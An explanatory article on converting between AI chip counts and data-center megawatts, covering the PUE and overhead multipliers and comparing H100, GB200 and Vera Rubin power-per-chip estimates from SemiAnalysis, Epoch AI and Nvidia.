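# All-in data-center power per AI accelerator

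## From the rating of one chip to the power of a whole site

All-in power per accelerator is the electrical power a data center needs for each AI chip in it, including the chip's share of the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Forecasters use the figure to convert between chip counts and megawatts. If a site will hold 100,000 chips, they can multiply by the figure to get the site's power needs and check whether the grid connection is large enough. They can also divide the megawatts in a permit or company announcement by the figure to get the number of chips.

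Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, usually doesn't know how many chips a site has, so it more often divides by the power per chip than multiplies by it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts often count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat that equipment can remove, convert the heat into the power supplied for computing, and divide by the power per chip. Any error in the power per chip therefore carries over to the estimated number of chips. A 100 MW site holds about 71,000 chips at 1.4 kW per chip, but 50,000 at 2.0 kW.

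### Four layers and a formula

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is its maker's rating for the maximum power it sustains, which is 700 W for Nvidia's H100. The server around it also powers CPUs, memory, storage, network cards, the links between GPUs and usually fans. Dividing the server's rated power by the number of accelerators inside gives server power per chip.

Besides AI servers, a cluster needs storage, a few management computers, and switches to connect the servers. IT power is the power that the servers and this other equipment draw together. The industry calls the capacity a site provides for this load "critical IT power". *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, excludes cooling and power delivery from it. Facility power is all the power the site needs, including cooling, lighting, and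 losses in transformers and backup-power systems.

Each step outward is a multiplication:

**facility power per chip = TDP × server overhead × IT overhead × PUE**

Server overhead is the server's rated power divided by the combined TDP of its accelerators. IT overhead is IT power divided by the power of the AI servers alone. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power.

To use invented numbers, a 1,000 W chip with a server overhead of 1.5, an IT overhead of 1.1 and a PUE of 1.2 needs 1,000 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1,980 W, or 1.98 kW, and 100,000 of them need 198 MW. Leaving out the PUE gives 1.65 kW of IT power per chip. An analyst who divides the site's 198 MW by 1.65 kW will get 120,000 chips, 20,000 more than the site can run.

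Epoch AI puts the three multipliers at 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4, using Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Their product is 2.44. On those figures, the GPUs account for about 41% of the site's power at peak, the rest of the servers for 22%, other IT equipment for 9% and the building for the remainder. Sources sometimes combine these multipliers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a separate dataset of GPU clusters, uses a single "system overhead" of 1.82 for everything between the chip and the building, taken from an H100 server's specifications. The comparable GB200 figure is 1.53 × 1.14, or 1.74. Most of the gap between 1.82 and 1.53 arises because 1.82 also covers the other IT equipment.

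### What PUE measures

PUE is the energy a facility uses over a period, usually a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period. The theoretical minimum is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility uses another 0.2 kWh for cooling, pumps and electrical losses for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, introduced the measure in 2007.

The ratio has succeeded more because operators can calculate it from meters they already have than because it is precise. It doesn't measure water use or whether the chips are doing useful work. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for following one site over time or for trends in large samples, and advises against using it to compare a handful of dissimilar sites.

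The boundary between facility and IT power complicates estimates of power per chip. Anything inside the server's case counts as IT, including losses in its power supplies, which can reach 5% according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?*. The server's fans also count as IT, although they are used for cooling. If a site draws 100 MW of IT power, including 10 MW for fans, and another 30 MW for the building (the numbers are again invented), its PUE is 1.30. Removing the fans and changing nothing else would cut total power from 130 to 120 MW but raise PUE to 1.33.

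In practice, liquid cooling also lowers the building's share, so PUE tends to improve, but by much less than total power falls. Vertiv, which sells cooling equipment, modeled a conversion to liquid cooling with Nvidia and reported the results in *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency*. Moving 75% of the cooling to liquid at the chip, together with warmer air and water settings, cut total power by 10.2% and PUE by 3.3%. At an intermediate step, total power fell by 1.8% and PUE did not change. Vertiv prefers a metric from 2013, total usage effectiveness, which divides facility energy by the energy that reaches processors, memory and storage, leaving fans out of the denominator.

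Measurements on real servers support this. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) ran identical training jobs on two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled with eight fans and one liquid-cooled with four. The air-cooled server averaged 6.2 kW and the liquid-cooled one 5.2 kW. The GPUs account for only about 150 W of the difference. Fans probably explain most of the rest, but the servers also had different CPUs, so the full 1 kW is an upper limit on what the cooling saved.

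*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect from a simulation. In its model of a site in Tampa, Florida, warm-water liquid cooling lowers annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and total energy by 37.9%, and removing fans accounts for 53% of the energy saving. This implies that fans used more than a quarter of the air-cooled site's IT energy. Patel and colleagues expect removing fans to save around 10% of a rack's power, and the whole difference between Latif's two servers is 16%, so the Tampa saving looks high for AI hardware.

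The server overhead factor in the formula includes fan power. A forecaster who takes that factor from an air-cooled server's data sheet and the PUE from a liquid-cooled building will overestimate the power per chip by counting fans that are not there.

### Which PUE, for which site

Published PUE averages range from below 1.1 to above 1.5. Google reports figures for its own sites every quarter in *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*. The Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory body, surveys operators of all kinds. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) recalculates the institute's survey average, giving larger sites more weight. For AI sites, forecasters often draw on a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

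| PUE | Kind of site | Period and type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's large data centers worldwide | 2025, annual average | Google |
| 1.14 | Specialized AI data centers in the US | 2023, annual average | Berkeley Lab, cited by Epoch AI |
| 1.36 | Surveyed sites, weighted by size | 2026 survey, annual average | Uptime Institute |
| 1.43 | All US data centers | 2023, annual average | Berkeley Lab, cited by Epoch AI |
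| 1.44 | Sites of 30 MW or more | Average, year not stated | Uptime Institute, cited by Epoch AI |
| 1.45 | Respondents' largest sites | 2026 survey, annual average | Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.52 | Surveyed sites, each counted once | 2026 survey, annual average | Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.2 | Hyperscalers | Current default for peak PUE | Epoch AI |
| 1.4 | Other operators | Current default for peak PUE | Epoch AI |

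The drop from 1.52 to 1.36 comes entirely from the weighting. An unweighted average counts a small company's server hall as much as a campus of several hundred megawatts, so it is the wrong average for calculating total power. Neither 1.52 nor 1.36 is specific to AI. The 1.14 figure is, but it describes 2023, and Google's 1.09 covers everything the company runs, from search to TPUs.

Hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large sites for their own services, have an advantage here because they choose both the servers and the building, and can design the two to tolerate the same temperatures. A landlord with many tenants has to cool whatever servers its tenants install. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 analysis on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's site, makes this argument using company reports. Amazon's cloud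 division paid for the analysis and ranks well in it, but the reasoning holds without the ranking.

### Hot days and peak PUE

The last two rows of the table show a different quantity, peak PUE, which Epoch AI defines as the facility's power *capacity* divided by its IT power capacity. Peak PUE determines how large a grid connection a given number of chips requires. It should exceed the annual average because cooling is hardest in summer.

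Liquid carries heat away from the chips, but the heat then has to leave the building, and dry equipment can only pass it to outside air that is cooler than the liquid. As the air warms, the temperature difference shrinks, so fans have to move more air, and their power rises with roughly the cube of their speed. When the air is too warm to cool the liquid by itself, chillers start, and their compressors need much more electricity than fans do.

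*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) simulates a liquid-cooled AI site in Virginia and in Texas, built to best practice without evaporative cooling. Annual PUE stays below 1.05, but PUE often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours and can stay high for 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. With a 100 MW connection, a PUE of 1.05 leaves 95 MW for computing and 1.15 leaves 87 MW. An operator who sized the site for the annual figure would have to throttle servers on summer afternoons. Most operators instead size for the peak and leave some capacity idle in winter.

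Evaporative cooling avoids much of the extra power that cooling needs in summer. Ren and colleagues estimate that it lowers peak hourly PUE by roughly 10 to 30% compared with dry cooling, and cite one company's figures for Central Europe of 1.35 with dry cooling and 1.10 with evaporation. Two Google campuses in Nevada show the same pattern. PUE at Storey County, which Ren and colleagues identify as air-cooled, rose from 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.22 in the third. At Henderson, which has a hotter climate but uses evaporation, it rose from 1.07 to 1.12. These are three-month averages, so PUE was presumably higher on the worst afternoons. For chillers alone, Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled models differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

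Liquid cooling at the chip does not determine how a site gets rid of its heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes a new AI data center with a closed liquid loop that still needs up to 8 million gallons of water a day for supplemental evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Warmer coolant may change this. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modeled liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities and found best-practice annual PUEs of 1.07 to 1.08 with either dry or evaporative cooling. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, because the modeled evaporative systems run spray pumps all the time. This is compatible with Ren's result, since the hottest hours have little effect on an annual ratio. Nvidia's Rubin systems accept coolant at up to 45 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter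 Than a Hot Tub*. At that temperature, Zhang and colleagues find that dry coolers suffice for 99.5% of the year across 77% of the world's land. A site that runs chillers only for the remaining 0.5%, about 44 hours a year, still needs the electrical capacity for them unless it slows its chips down.

The best-practice values also assume very efficient equipment, including backup-power units that lose only 1%. Ko's Tampa model, in which those units lose 6% and a fifth of the servers' heat still goes into room air, has a PUE of 1.25. Using warmer coolant to lower PUE can also increase total energy use, because chips leak more current when they run warmer. In Zhang's model of a San Francisco data center with evaporative cooling, total energy use is lowest with coolant at 21 °C, although PUE keeps falling at higher temperatures.

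"Peak PUE" can also mean the highest ratio reached at any time in the year. Ko and colleagues seem to use it this way when they report 1.48 for their liquid-cooled site. This may not be the right ratio for sizing the grid connection, because PUE can be highest when the servers are nearly idle but the pumps and lights are still running, and the whole site then draws little power.

Epoch AI's defaults are less certain than the definition suggests. It got 1.4 by averaging Uptime's 1.44 with SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for a typical rented data center, and neither is a peak value. Epoch AI's reasoning about summer heat implies that 1.4 should be slightly low for the sites behind those two figures, but it is probably too high for a new liquid-cooled site with some evaporative cooling.

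### Capacity and average draw

TDP and server ratings are nameplate values, meaning rated maximums, so the formula with a peak PUE gives capacity, the power the owner must build or reserve for each chip. Grid connections and construction plans depend on capacity. Average draw, also given in kilowatts per chip, is the average power that the chip and its share of the site use over a stated period. It is lower than capacity because servers seldom run at their ratings around the clock, and it determines electricity bills, emissions and national energy totals.

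Patel and colleagues work through a cluster of 20,480 H100s whose critical IT capacity happens to equal its average draw from the grid. At 1,389 W of IT power per GPU, the cluster needs 28.4 MW of critical IT capacity. They assume that the equipment draws 80% of that on average, then multiply by a PUE of 1.25 to get the average draw from the grid. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, this is also 28.4 MW. Per chip, the IT capacity and the average facility draw are therefore both 1.39 kW, while the average IT draw is 1.11 kW and the facility capacity, at the same PUE, is 1.74 kW.

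## The 1.4-kilowatt figure for the H100 and why estimates differ

The "1.4 kW per H100" that other forecasters quote comes from the 1,389 W per GPU in that example. People who quote it sometimes miss that it is IT power and excludes the building's cooling.

Patel and colleagues start from the DGX H100, Nvidia's own-brand eight-GPU server. At 10,200 W per server, each GPU's share is 1,275 W. The GPU itself is rated at 700 W, and the other 575 W is its share of the rest of the server, including two Intel processors, 2 TB of memory, network cards and the switches that link the eight GPUs. Storage, management servers and external network switches raise the total to 11,112 W per server, or 1,389 W per GPU.

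### The Nvidia list behind the figure

NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists the power of each component in a full SuperPOD, the company's standard cluster design, which has 127 servers and 1,016 GPUs. The list belongs to a design guide from NVIDIA (2023), ten months older than the SemiAnalysis article. Grouped by function and divided by 1,016, it comes to:

| Equipment | Expected average, W per GPU | Expected peak, W per GPU |
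|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 servers | 1,275 | 1,275 |
| Switches for the GPU network | 65 | 81 |
| Switches for the storage network | 22 | 27 |
| Storage | 17 | 21 |
| Management servers | 6 | 7 |
| Management switches | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,389 | 1,419 |

SemiAnalysis almost certainly used this list. Its annual energy total for the 20,480-GPU cluster is 249,185 MWh. Multiplying the unrounded sum of Nvidia's average column, 1,388.95 W per GPU, by the number of GPUs and the hours in a year gives the same total to the last digit.

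The word "average" is misleading for the servers. Patel and colleagues call 10.2 kW the "expected average power" of a DGX H100, as does Nvidia's list, but the list also gives 10,200 W as the expected peak, and the specifications on the same page give "10.2 kW max". NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* also uses it as the peak demand for sizing circuits. Nvidia explains in a footnote that these servers run at or near peak continuously on AI work. So 10.2 kW is a maximum that Nvidia also uses as an average, and the 1,389 W combines servers at their maximum with switches and storage at their expected average. Because the servers draw most of the power, putting everything at peak adds only 2%.

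Patel and colleagues next multiply the 10.2 kW by 80% to get average use. This is legitimate because 10.2 kW is a maximum. If it were a true average, the multiplication would discount the idle time twice. However, the 80% is an assumption made for the example. Based on Nvidia's footnote, it would be closer to 100%, while the 6.2 kW average that Latif and colleagues measured on an air-cooled server suggests a lower figure.

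### One number for two quantities

The 80% utilization and the example's PUE of 1.25 happen to cancel out. The average facility draw per GPU would be 1.56 kW at 90% utilization and the same PUE, or 1.22 kW at 80% utilization and a PUE of 1.1.

Patel and colleagues seem to rely on the same cancellation when they convert an International Energy Agency forecast. The agency expected AI data centers to use 90 TWh a year by 2026, an average of 10.3 GW. Patel and colleagues equate this with about 10 GW of critical IT capacity, or 7.3 million H100s. At a PUE of 1.1, the same energy would support 11.7 GW of IT capacity and about 8.4 million H100s. The 10 GW figure alone doesn't show that the conversion depends on the PUE.

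### The 100,000-GPU cluster

Three months later, SemiAnalysis published a higher estimate. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that a 100,000-GPU cluster needs about 150 MW of critical IT power, or 1.5 kW per GPU, though it gives the total as 155 MW at one point.

The components they list add up to less than that. A 700 W chip, 575 W for the rest of the server and about 10% more for equipment outside the server make 1.40 kW, or 140 MW for the cluster. Some of the missing 10 to 15 MW is probably networking, because larger clusters need more layers of switches and more optical links. A spine switch, which connects other switches, uses 747 W with copper cables and up to 1,500 W with optical transceivers. But by a rough count, a third full layer of switches, at the 1,376 W per switch that Nvidia lists, would add only about 43 W per GPU, or 4 MW for the cluster. The rest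 may come from rounding and from the spare servers that Patel and Nishball say such clusters must keep on site.

They also say the cluster would use 1.59 TWh a year, which averages 181 MW over 8,760 hours, or 1.8 kW per GPU at the grid. This per-GPU figure is inferred from their totals, as is the following explanation for it. If the equipment averaged 80% of 150 MW, the PUE would have to be about 1.5, but Patel and colleagues had written that most AI data centers aim for less than 1.3. The total much more likely assumes full load all year and a PUE of about 1.2. In that case, 1.8 kW is the facility's capacity per GPU rather than its average power use.

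SemiAnalysis seems to have kept this convention for training runs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates the power of GPUs, CPUs, networking and storage, then multiplies it by the PUE of a typical colocation site, which rents space to tenants. It reports the result as energy per token, the unit of text a model processes. In its 8-bit training test on a GPT-3-sized model, a million tokens cost 54.2 cents at $1.42 per GPU-hour, so each GPU processes about 728 tokens a second. At 2.46 joules per token, that is 1.79 kW per GPU. The same arithmetic gives 1.78 kW for Llama 3 405B, a larger model from Meta. The runs measured speed, but the power is an estimate, so these results don't independently confirm the 1.8 kW figure.

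Most of the gap between SemiAnalysis's 1.4 kW and 1.8 kW at the grid therefore comes from whether it applied the 80% factor. Its estimate of the hardware's power has barely changed. Its current listing, *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, gives 1.37 kW as the "all-in power per chip". Despite the name, this is almost certainly IT power, since it is within 2% of the 2024 IT figure.

### Aschenbrenner's 1 kW

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 1,400 W per H100 in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He notes that an H100 is rated at 700 W and that a data center also needs power for cooling, networking and storage. SemiAnalysis's figure is for critical IT power, which excludes cooling, so his description of it is wrong. His description does fit the average grid draw per GPU in the 20,480-GPU example.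 But he is discussing how much power a company must secure for a cluster, so the relevant figure is facility capacity, which is 1.74 kW per H100 at SemiAnalysis's PUE.

His table of the largest training clusters assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout, not 1.4 kW, so 100,000 of them in 2024 need 100 MW, a million in 2026 need 1 GW, and 100 million in 2030 need 100 GW. He calls these rough back-of-the-envelope calculations. He also expects some limited further gains in computation per watt. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing performance, so these gains would reduce the power each one needs.

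A constant 1 kW is too low for the early rows. The 2022 row gives 10 MW for the cluster that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner estimates that this cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. At 400 W each, those chips alone would need all 10 MW. In 2024, when the H100 was the standard chip, 100 MW would not have covered the 127.5 MW rated power of the servers for 100,000 GPUs.

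The 1.4 kW figure may be too high for the later rows. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that data-center power per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 and 1.0 kW in 2024 to 0.7 kW in 2026 and 0.55 kW in 2027. At 0.7 kW per chip, Aschenbrenner's million-chip cluster for 2026 would need 0.7 GW. Dean's values are for a mix of AI chips that includes Google's TPUs, so his 1.0 kW for 2024 is not an estimate for the H100 itself.

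### Epoch AI's successive values

Epoch AI has published several multipliers for converting a chip's rated power into facility power. Its 2024 study of whether AI training can keep scaling through 2030 estimates peak demand at 1,700 W per H100. In a note, Epoch AI divides the SuperPOD's total power, rounded to 1.4 MW, by 1,016 GPUs and by 700 W to get an overhead factor of 1.96. It then applies a PUE of 1.2, taken from an earlier paper on the carbon emissions of training, to get 700 × 1.96 × 1.2 = 1,646 W, which it rounds up to 1,700 W. Without intermediate rounding, the result is 1,667 W. This estimate uses the same hardware as SemiAnalysis's 1,389 W figure but adds the building's overhead. Epoch AI used it to estimate a power demand of 27 MW for the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

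*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Epoch AI staff, uses an overhead factor of 2.03, which matches the peak column of Nvidia's list (1,419 ÷ 700). Its PUE for specialized AI data centers falls from 1.14 in 2023 to 1.12 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. With the 2024 value, an H100 needs 1.59 kW.

Epoch AI's documentation for the same dataset instead gives a "system overhead" of 1.82, which is the ratio for the DGX server alone (10,200 ÷ 8 ÷ 700). Despite its description, this figure therefore seems to leave out the switches and storage outside the server. This also means that the gap between 1.82 and the 1.53 for the newer GB200 racks is mostly a difference between the servers.

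At a PUE of 1.14 the formula gives 1.45 kW per H100, and at 1.10 it gives 1.40 kW. This difference shows up in the published figures for xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s. Pilz and colleagues put it at about 300 MW, while Epoch AI's dataset page lists 280 MW, which is 200,000 × 1.40 kW. This 1.40 kW includes the cooling that SemiAnalysis excludes and leaves out the external network that SemiAnalysis counts. These two differences nearly cancel, so its closeness to SemiAnalysis's 1,389 W does not confirm that figure.

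Epoch AI's later multiplier of 2.44 gives 1.71 kW for an H100, which is close to the 2024 value, but again partly by coincidence. The multiplier uses GB200 factors that imply only 1.22 kW of IT power for a 700 W chip, less than the H100 server's rated power per GPU. Its high peak PUE of 1.4 offsets this. The same PUE with the H100's own IT power of 1,389 W would give 1.94 kW.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies every chip's rated power by 2.5, a rounded figure based on GB200 racks, so each H100 counts for 1.75 kW. This shortcut is reasonable for a total across many kinds of chip, but it is a poor way to size an H100 cluster.

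### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to a cluster of 100,000 H100s. "Peak" includes rated capacity.

| Estimate | Layer counted | Peak or average | PUE | MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating alone | Chips | Peak | None | 70 |
| NVIDIA, DGX H100 | Servers | Peak | None | 128 |
| SemiAnalysis, current listing | IT, apparently | Peak, apparently | None | 137 |
| Patel and colleagues, capacity | IT | Peak | None | 139 |
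| Patel and colleagues, grid draw | Facility | Average, at 80% | 1.25 | 139 |
| The same hardware at full load | Facility | Peak | 1.25 | 174 |
| Patel and Nishball, 2024, capacity | IT | Peak | None | 150–155 |
| Patel and Nishball, 2024, from annual energy | Facility | Average, apparently at full load | About 1.2, implied | 181 |
| Patel and Nishball, 2025, from energy per token | Facility | Average during training | Typical colocation | 179 |
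| Situational Awareness, working figure | Whole cluster | Not distinguished | None given | 100 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Facility | Peak | 1.2 | 170 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Facility | Peak | 1.12 | 159 |
| Epoch AI, 1.82 formula | Servers and building | Peak | 1.14 | 145 |
| Epoch AI, 2.44 multiplier | Facility | Peak | 1.4 | 171 |
| Epoch AI, 2.5 multiplier | Facility | Peak | Within the 2.5 | 175 |

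One gigawatt supports a million H100s at 1.0 kW each, 720,000 at 1.39 kW, 689,000 at 1.45 kW, 588,000 at 1.7 kW, 571,000 at 1.75 kW and about 551,000 at 1.8 kW.

The right divisor depends on what the gigawatt measures. If it is critical IT capacity, it can power 720,000 H100s on SemiAnalysis's hardware, and dividing by Epoch AI's 1.7 kW would undercount them by 18%. If it is a grid connection that also has to run the cooling, at a PUE of 1.25, it can power 576,000, and dividing by 1.39 kW would overcount them by 25%. If it is average use over a year, the number is again 720,000, provided the 80% holds. Announcements often give a number of megawatts without specifying which of these it is.

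### What separates the estimates

Much of the spread arises because estimates include different layers of equipment. For identical hardware, the power per H100 is 1.28 kW for the server, 1.39 kW with the rest of the IT equipment and 1.74 kW with the building at a PUE of 1.25. Pilz and colleagues use owner-reported power for 15% of their systems, and they warn that some owners report only critical IT load while others include the whole site. They find a correlation of 0.97 between reported and calculated power, but we can't tell from this which layer is right. Their systems differ enormously in size, which tends to raise the correlation, and a multiplier that was 25% too high for all of them would leave it unchanged.

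The choice of PUE has a comparable effect on estimates of facility power. Using Epoch AI's 1.4 instead of Pilz's 1.10 for 2025 raises the estimate from 1.53 to 1.94 kW for the same 1,389 W. Part of this difference again comes from mismatched definitions, since one PUE is an annual average and the other is a peak. Assuming 80% utilization instead of 100% lowers any of these results by a fifth.

The reference design matters less but still has some effect. Without PUE, the estimates imply between 1.22 and 1.55 kW of IT power per H100. The lowest estimate uses ratios from a different server, and the next, 1.28 kW, omits the external network. The rest range from 1.37 to 1.55 kW, a spread of about 13%, and the highest is for a cluster a hundred times the size of Nvidia's SuperPOD.

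SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues all arrive at about 1.4 kW of IT power per H100, but they drew on the same Nvidia design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Patel and colleagues consider that design somewhat overprovisioned in storage and other items compared with servers based on HGX, the eight-GPU board that Nvidia supplies to other server makers. A company that builds its own H100 cluster may therefore need slightly less IT power per GPU than estimates based on Nvidia's design.

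## Power per chip in newer Nvidia racks and in Google and Amazon chips

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack works as one machine, with 72 GPUs and 36 Nvidia Grace CPUs. The GPUs belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, and each is rated at 1,200 W.

### The GB200 rack

The rack's 72 GPUs alone need 86.4 kW, at 1,200 W each. With Epoch AI's server overhead of 1.53, the rack needs about 132 kW, or 1.84 kW per GPU. The IT overhead of 1.14 raises this to 2.09 kW. Total facility power per GPU is then 2.51 kW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 2.93 kW at a peak PUE of 1.4. A 1 GW grid connection can therefore run between 341,000 and 398,000 of these GPUs.

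NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* rates one "scalable unit" of its GB200 cluster design at 1.2 MW, and *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture* lists eight racks per unit. That is 2.08 kW for each of the unit's 576 GPUs, within 1% of Epoch AI's IT figure. The two figures are not independent, because Epoch AI took the 1.14 ratio from the same design (1.2 MW divided by eight racks of 132 kW).

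The product of the two factors, 1.74, is more certain than either factor alone because it is close to the unit's rated power divided by the combined rating of its GPUs. That ratio doesn't depend on how the power splits between the racks and everything else. The individual factors do depend on the rack's rating, which varies between sources. Introl's *Physical Infrastructure for 1200W GPUs*, a vendor's blog post, implies about 120 kW, which would change the factors to 1.39 and 1.25 and leave the product at 1.74. Nvidia's 1.2 MW is a round number and could stand for anything from 1.15 to 1.25 MW, so the IT power could be between 2.00 and 2.17 kW per GPU.

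### Why the overhead ratio fell

Server overhead fell from 1.82 in the H100 server to 1.53 in the GB200 rack because the GPU's own rating rose by 500 W. The rest of the server takes more power per GPU than before, about 636 W compared with 575 W.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* explains part of the 636 W. Two GPUs and a Grace CPU form a 2,700 W "superchip", and the CPU and its connections use 300 W of that, or 150 W per GPU. The remaining 490 W or so presumably covers the switches that link all 72 GPUs, network cards, power-conversion losses and some fans, since the rack uses air as well as liquid cooling.

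SemiAnalysis lists an "all-in power per chip" for each system in InferenceX, its benchmark of how efficiently chips run AI models. The figures come from its listings *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, *NVIDIA B200* and *NVIDIA B300*, and from its H100 listing.

| System | GPU rating, W | All-in, kW | All-in minus GPU, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight-GPU server | 700 | 1.37 | 670 |
| B200, eight-GPU server | 1,000 | 1.71 | 710 |
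| B300, eight-GPU server | 1,200 | 1.90 | 700 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 | 1.87 | 670 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 | 2.12 | 720 |

The GPU's rating doubles across the table, while the rest of the power per GPU stays at about 700 W. Overhead in these figures is therefore closer to a fixed amount than a multiple of the GPU's rating, so applying the GB200's factor of 1.74 to a chip with a higher rating overestimates its power. For the GB300, multiplying 1,400 W by that factor gives 2.44 kW of IT power, while adding the 250 W difference between SemiAnalysis's two figures to Epoch AI's GB200 value gives 2.34 kW.

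### What SemiAnalysis's "all-in" covers

According to SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness*, these figures include facility overhead. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explain in *InferenceMAX™*, the article that launched the benchmark under its earlier name, that they add up the TDP of every component in the data center and include cooling and electrical losses.

SemiAnalysis's figures look too small to include building overhead. The B300 edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four eight-GPU servers in a rack of about 56 kW, or 1.75 kW per GPU. Adding 9% for other IT equipment, as in the H100 design, gives 1.91 kW. SemiAnalysis's figure is 1.9 kW, which leaves no room for building overhead. Dividing its GB200 figure by 1.35, its PUE for a typical rented data center, would leave 1.39 kW of IT power per GPU. The superchip alone accounts for 1.35 kW of that, leaving 0.04 kW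 for all other IT equipment.

SemiAnalysis's estimate for xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis supports the same conclusion. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200s, or 1.82 kW each. This figure roughly represents IT power alone, because cooling capacity has to match the heat from the computing equipment and excludes the electricity the chillers themselves use.

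The description could still be right if SemiAnalysis assumes a PUE near 1.1 and servers that use less power than Nvidia's. Because it is explicit, it is less certain that the H100's 1.37 kW is IT power, but all the figures in the list are still more likely to be IT power than facility power. A gigawatt supports 535,000 GPUs if the GB200's 1.87 kW is facility power, but only 382,000 to 446,000 if it is IT power, at peak PUEs of 1.4 and 1.2 respectively.

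### Vera Rubin and Kyber

Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, again has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GPU has two default power settings, 1,800 W ("Max-Q") and 2,300 W ("Max-P"), according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The hardware is the same for both, and the operator chooses between them in software. Max-P increases the rack's power by 20% over Max-Q but improves performance by much less than 20%.

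Hashrate Index puts the rack at about 190 kW on the lower setting, Max-Q, and 230 kW on the higher one, Max-P. Server power per GPU is then 2.64 kW on Max-Q and 3.19 kW on Max-P, and the server overhead falls to 1.47 and 1.39, respectively. Assuming the IT overhead stays at 1.14 for this rack, IT power per GPU would be 3.0 kW on Max-Q and 3.6 kW on Max-P. Facility power per GPU would be 3.6 to 4.2 kW on Max-Q and 4.4 to 5.1 kW on Max-P.

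A 100 MW site with a peak PUE of 1.2 could therefore hold 27,700 Rubin GPUs on one setting and 22,900 on the other. Operators can also set any other power limit up to 2,300 W, and Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below the maximum. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises power-management software that lets a site run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. The 40% figure is a seller's best case, but any site that uses such software will hold more chips than you would get by dividing its capacity by the chips' power ratings.

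| System | GPU rating, W | Server power per GPU, kW | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, eight-GPU server | 1,200 | 1.75 | In use |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 | 1.84 | In use |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 | About 2.1, estimated | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Max-Q | 1,800 | 2.64 | Engineering samples in July 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Max-P | 2,300 | 3.19 | Engineering samples in July 2026 |
| Rubin, eight-GPU server | Setting not stated | 3.52 | Published design |
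| Kyber rack | Not confirmed | About 4.2, if 600 kW and 144 GPUs | Projected |

The GB300 estimate adds the 250 W difference given by SemiAnalysis to the figure for the GB200 rack. The figure for the eight-GPU Rubin server comes from the Rubin edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which lists a rack of eight servers at about 225 kW.

The Rubin figures have had little testing in the field. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the first published results came from a pre-production rack at the cloud company CoreWeave that was not networked to other racks. Rubin tolerates warm coolant, which could lower a building's PUE, but the paper uses the same PUE for all the liquid-cooled systems it compares because most data centers have to accommodate several kinds of system.

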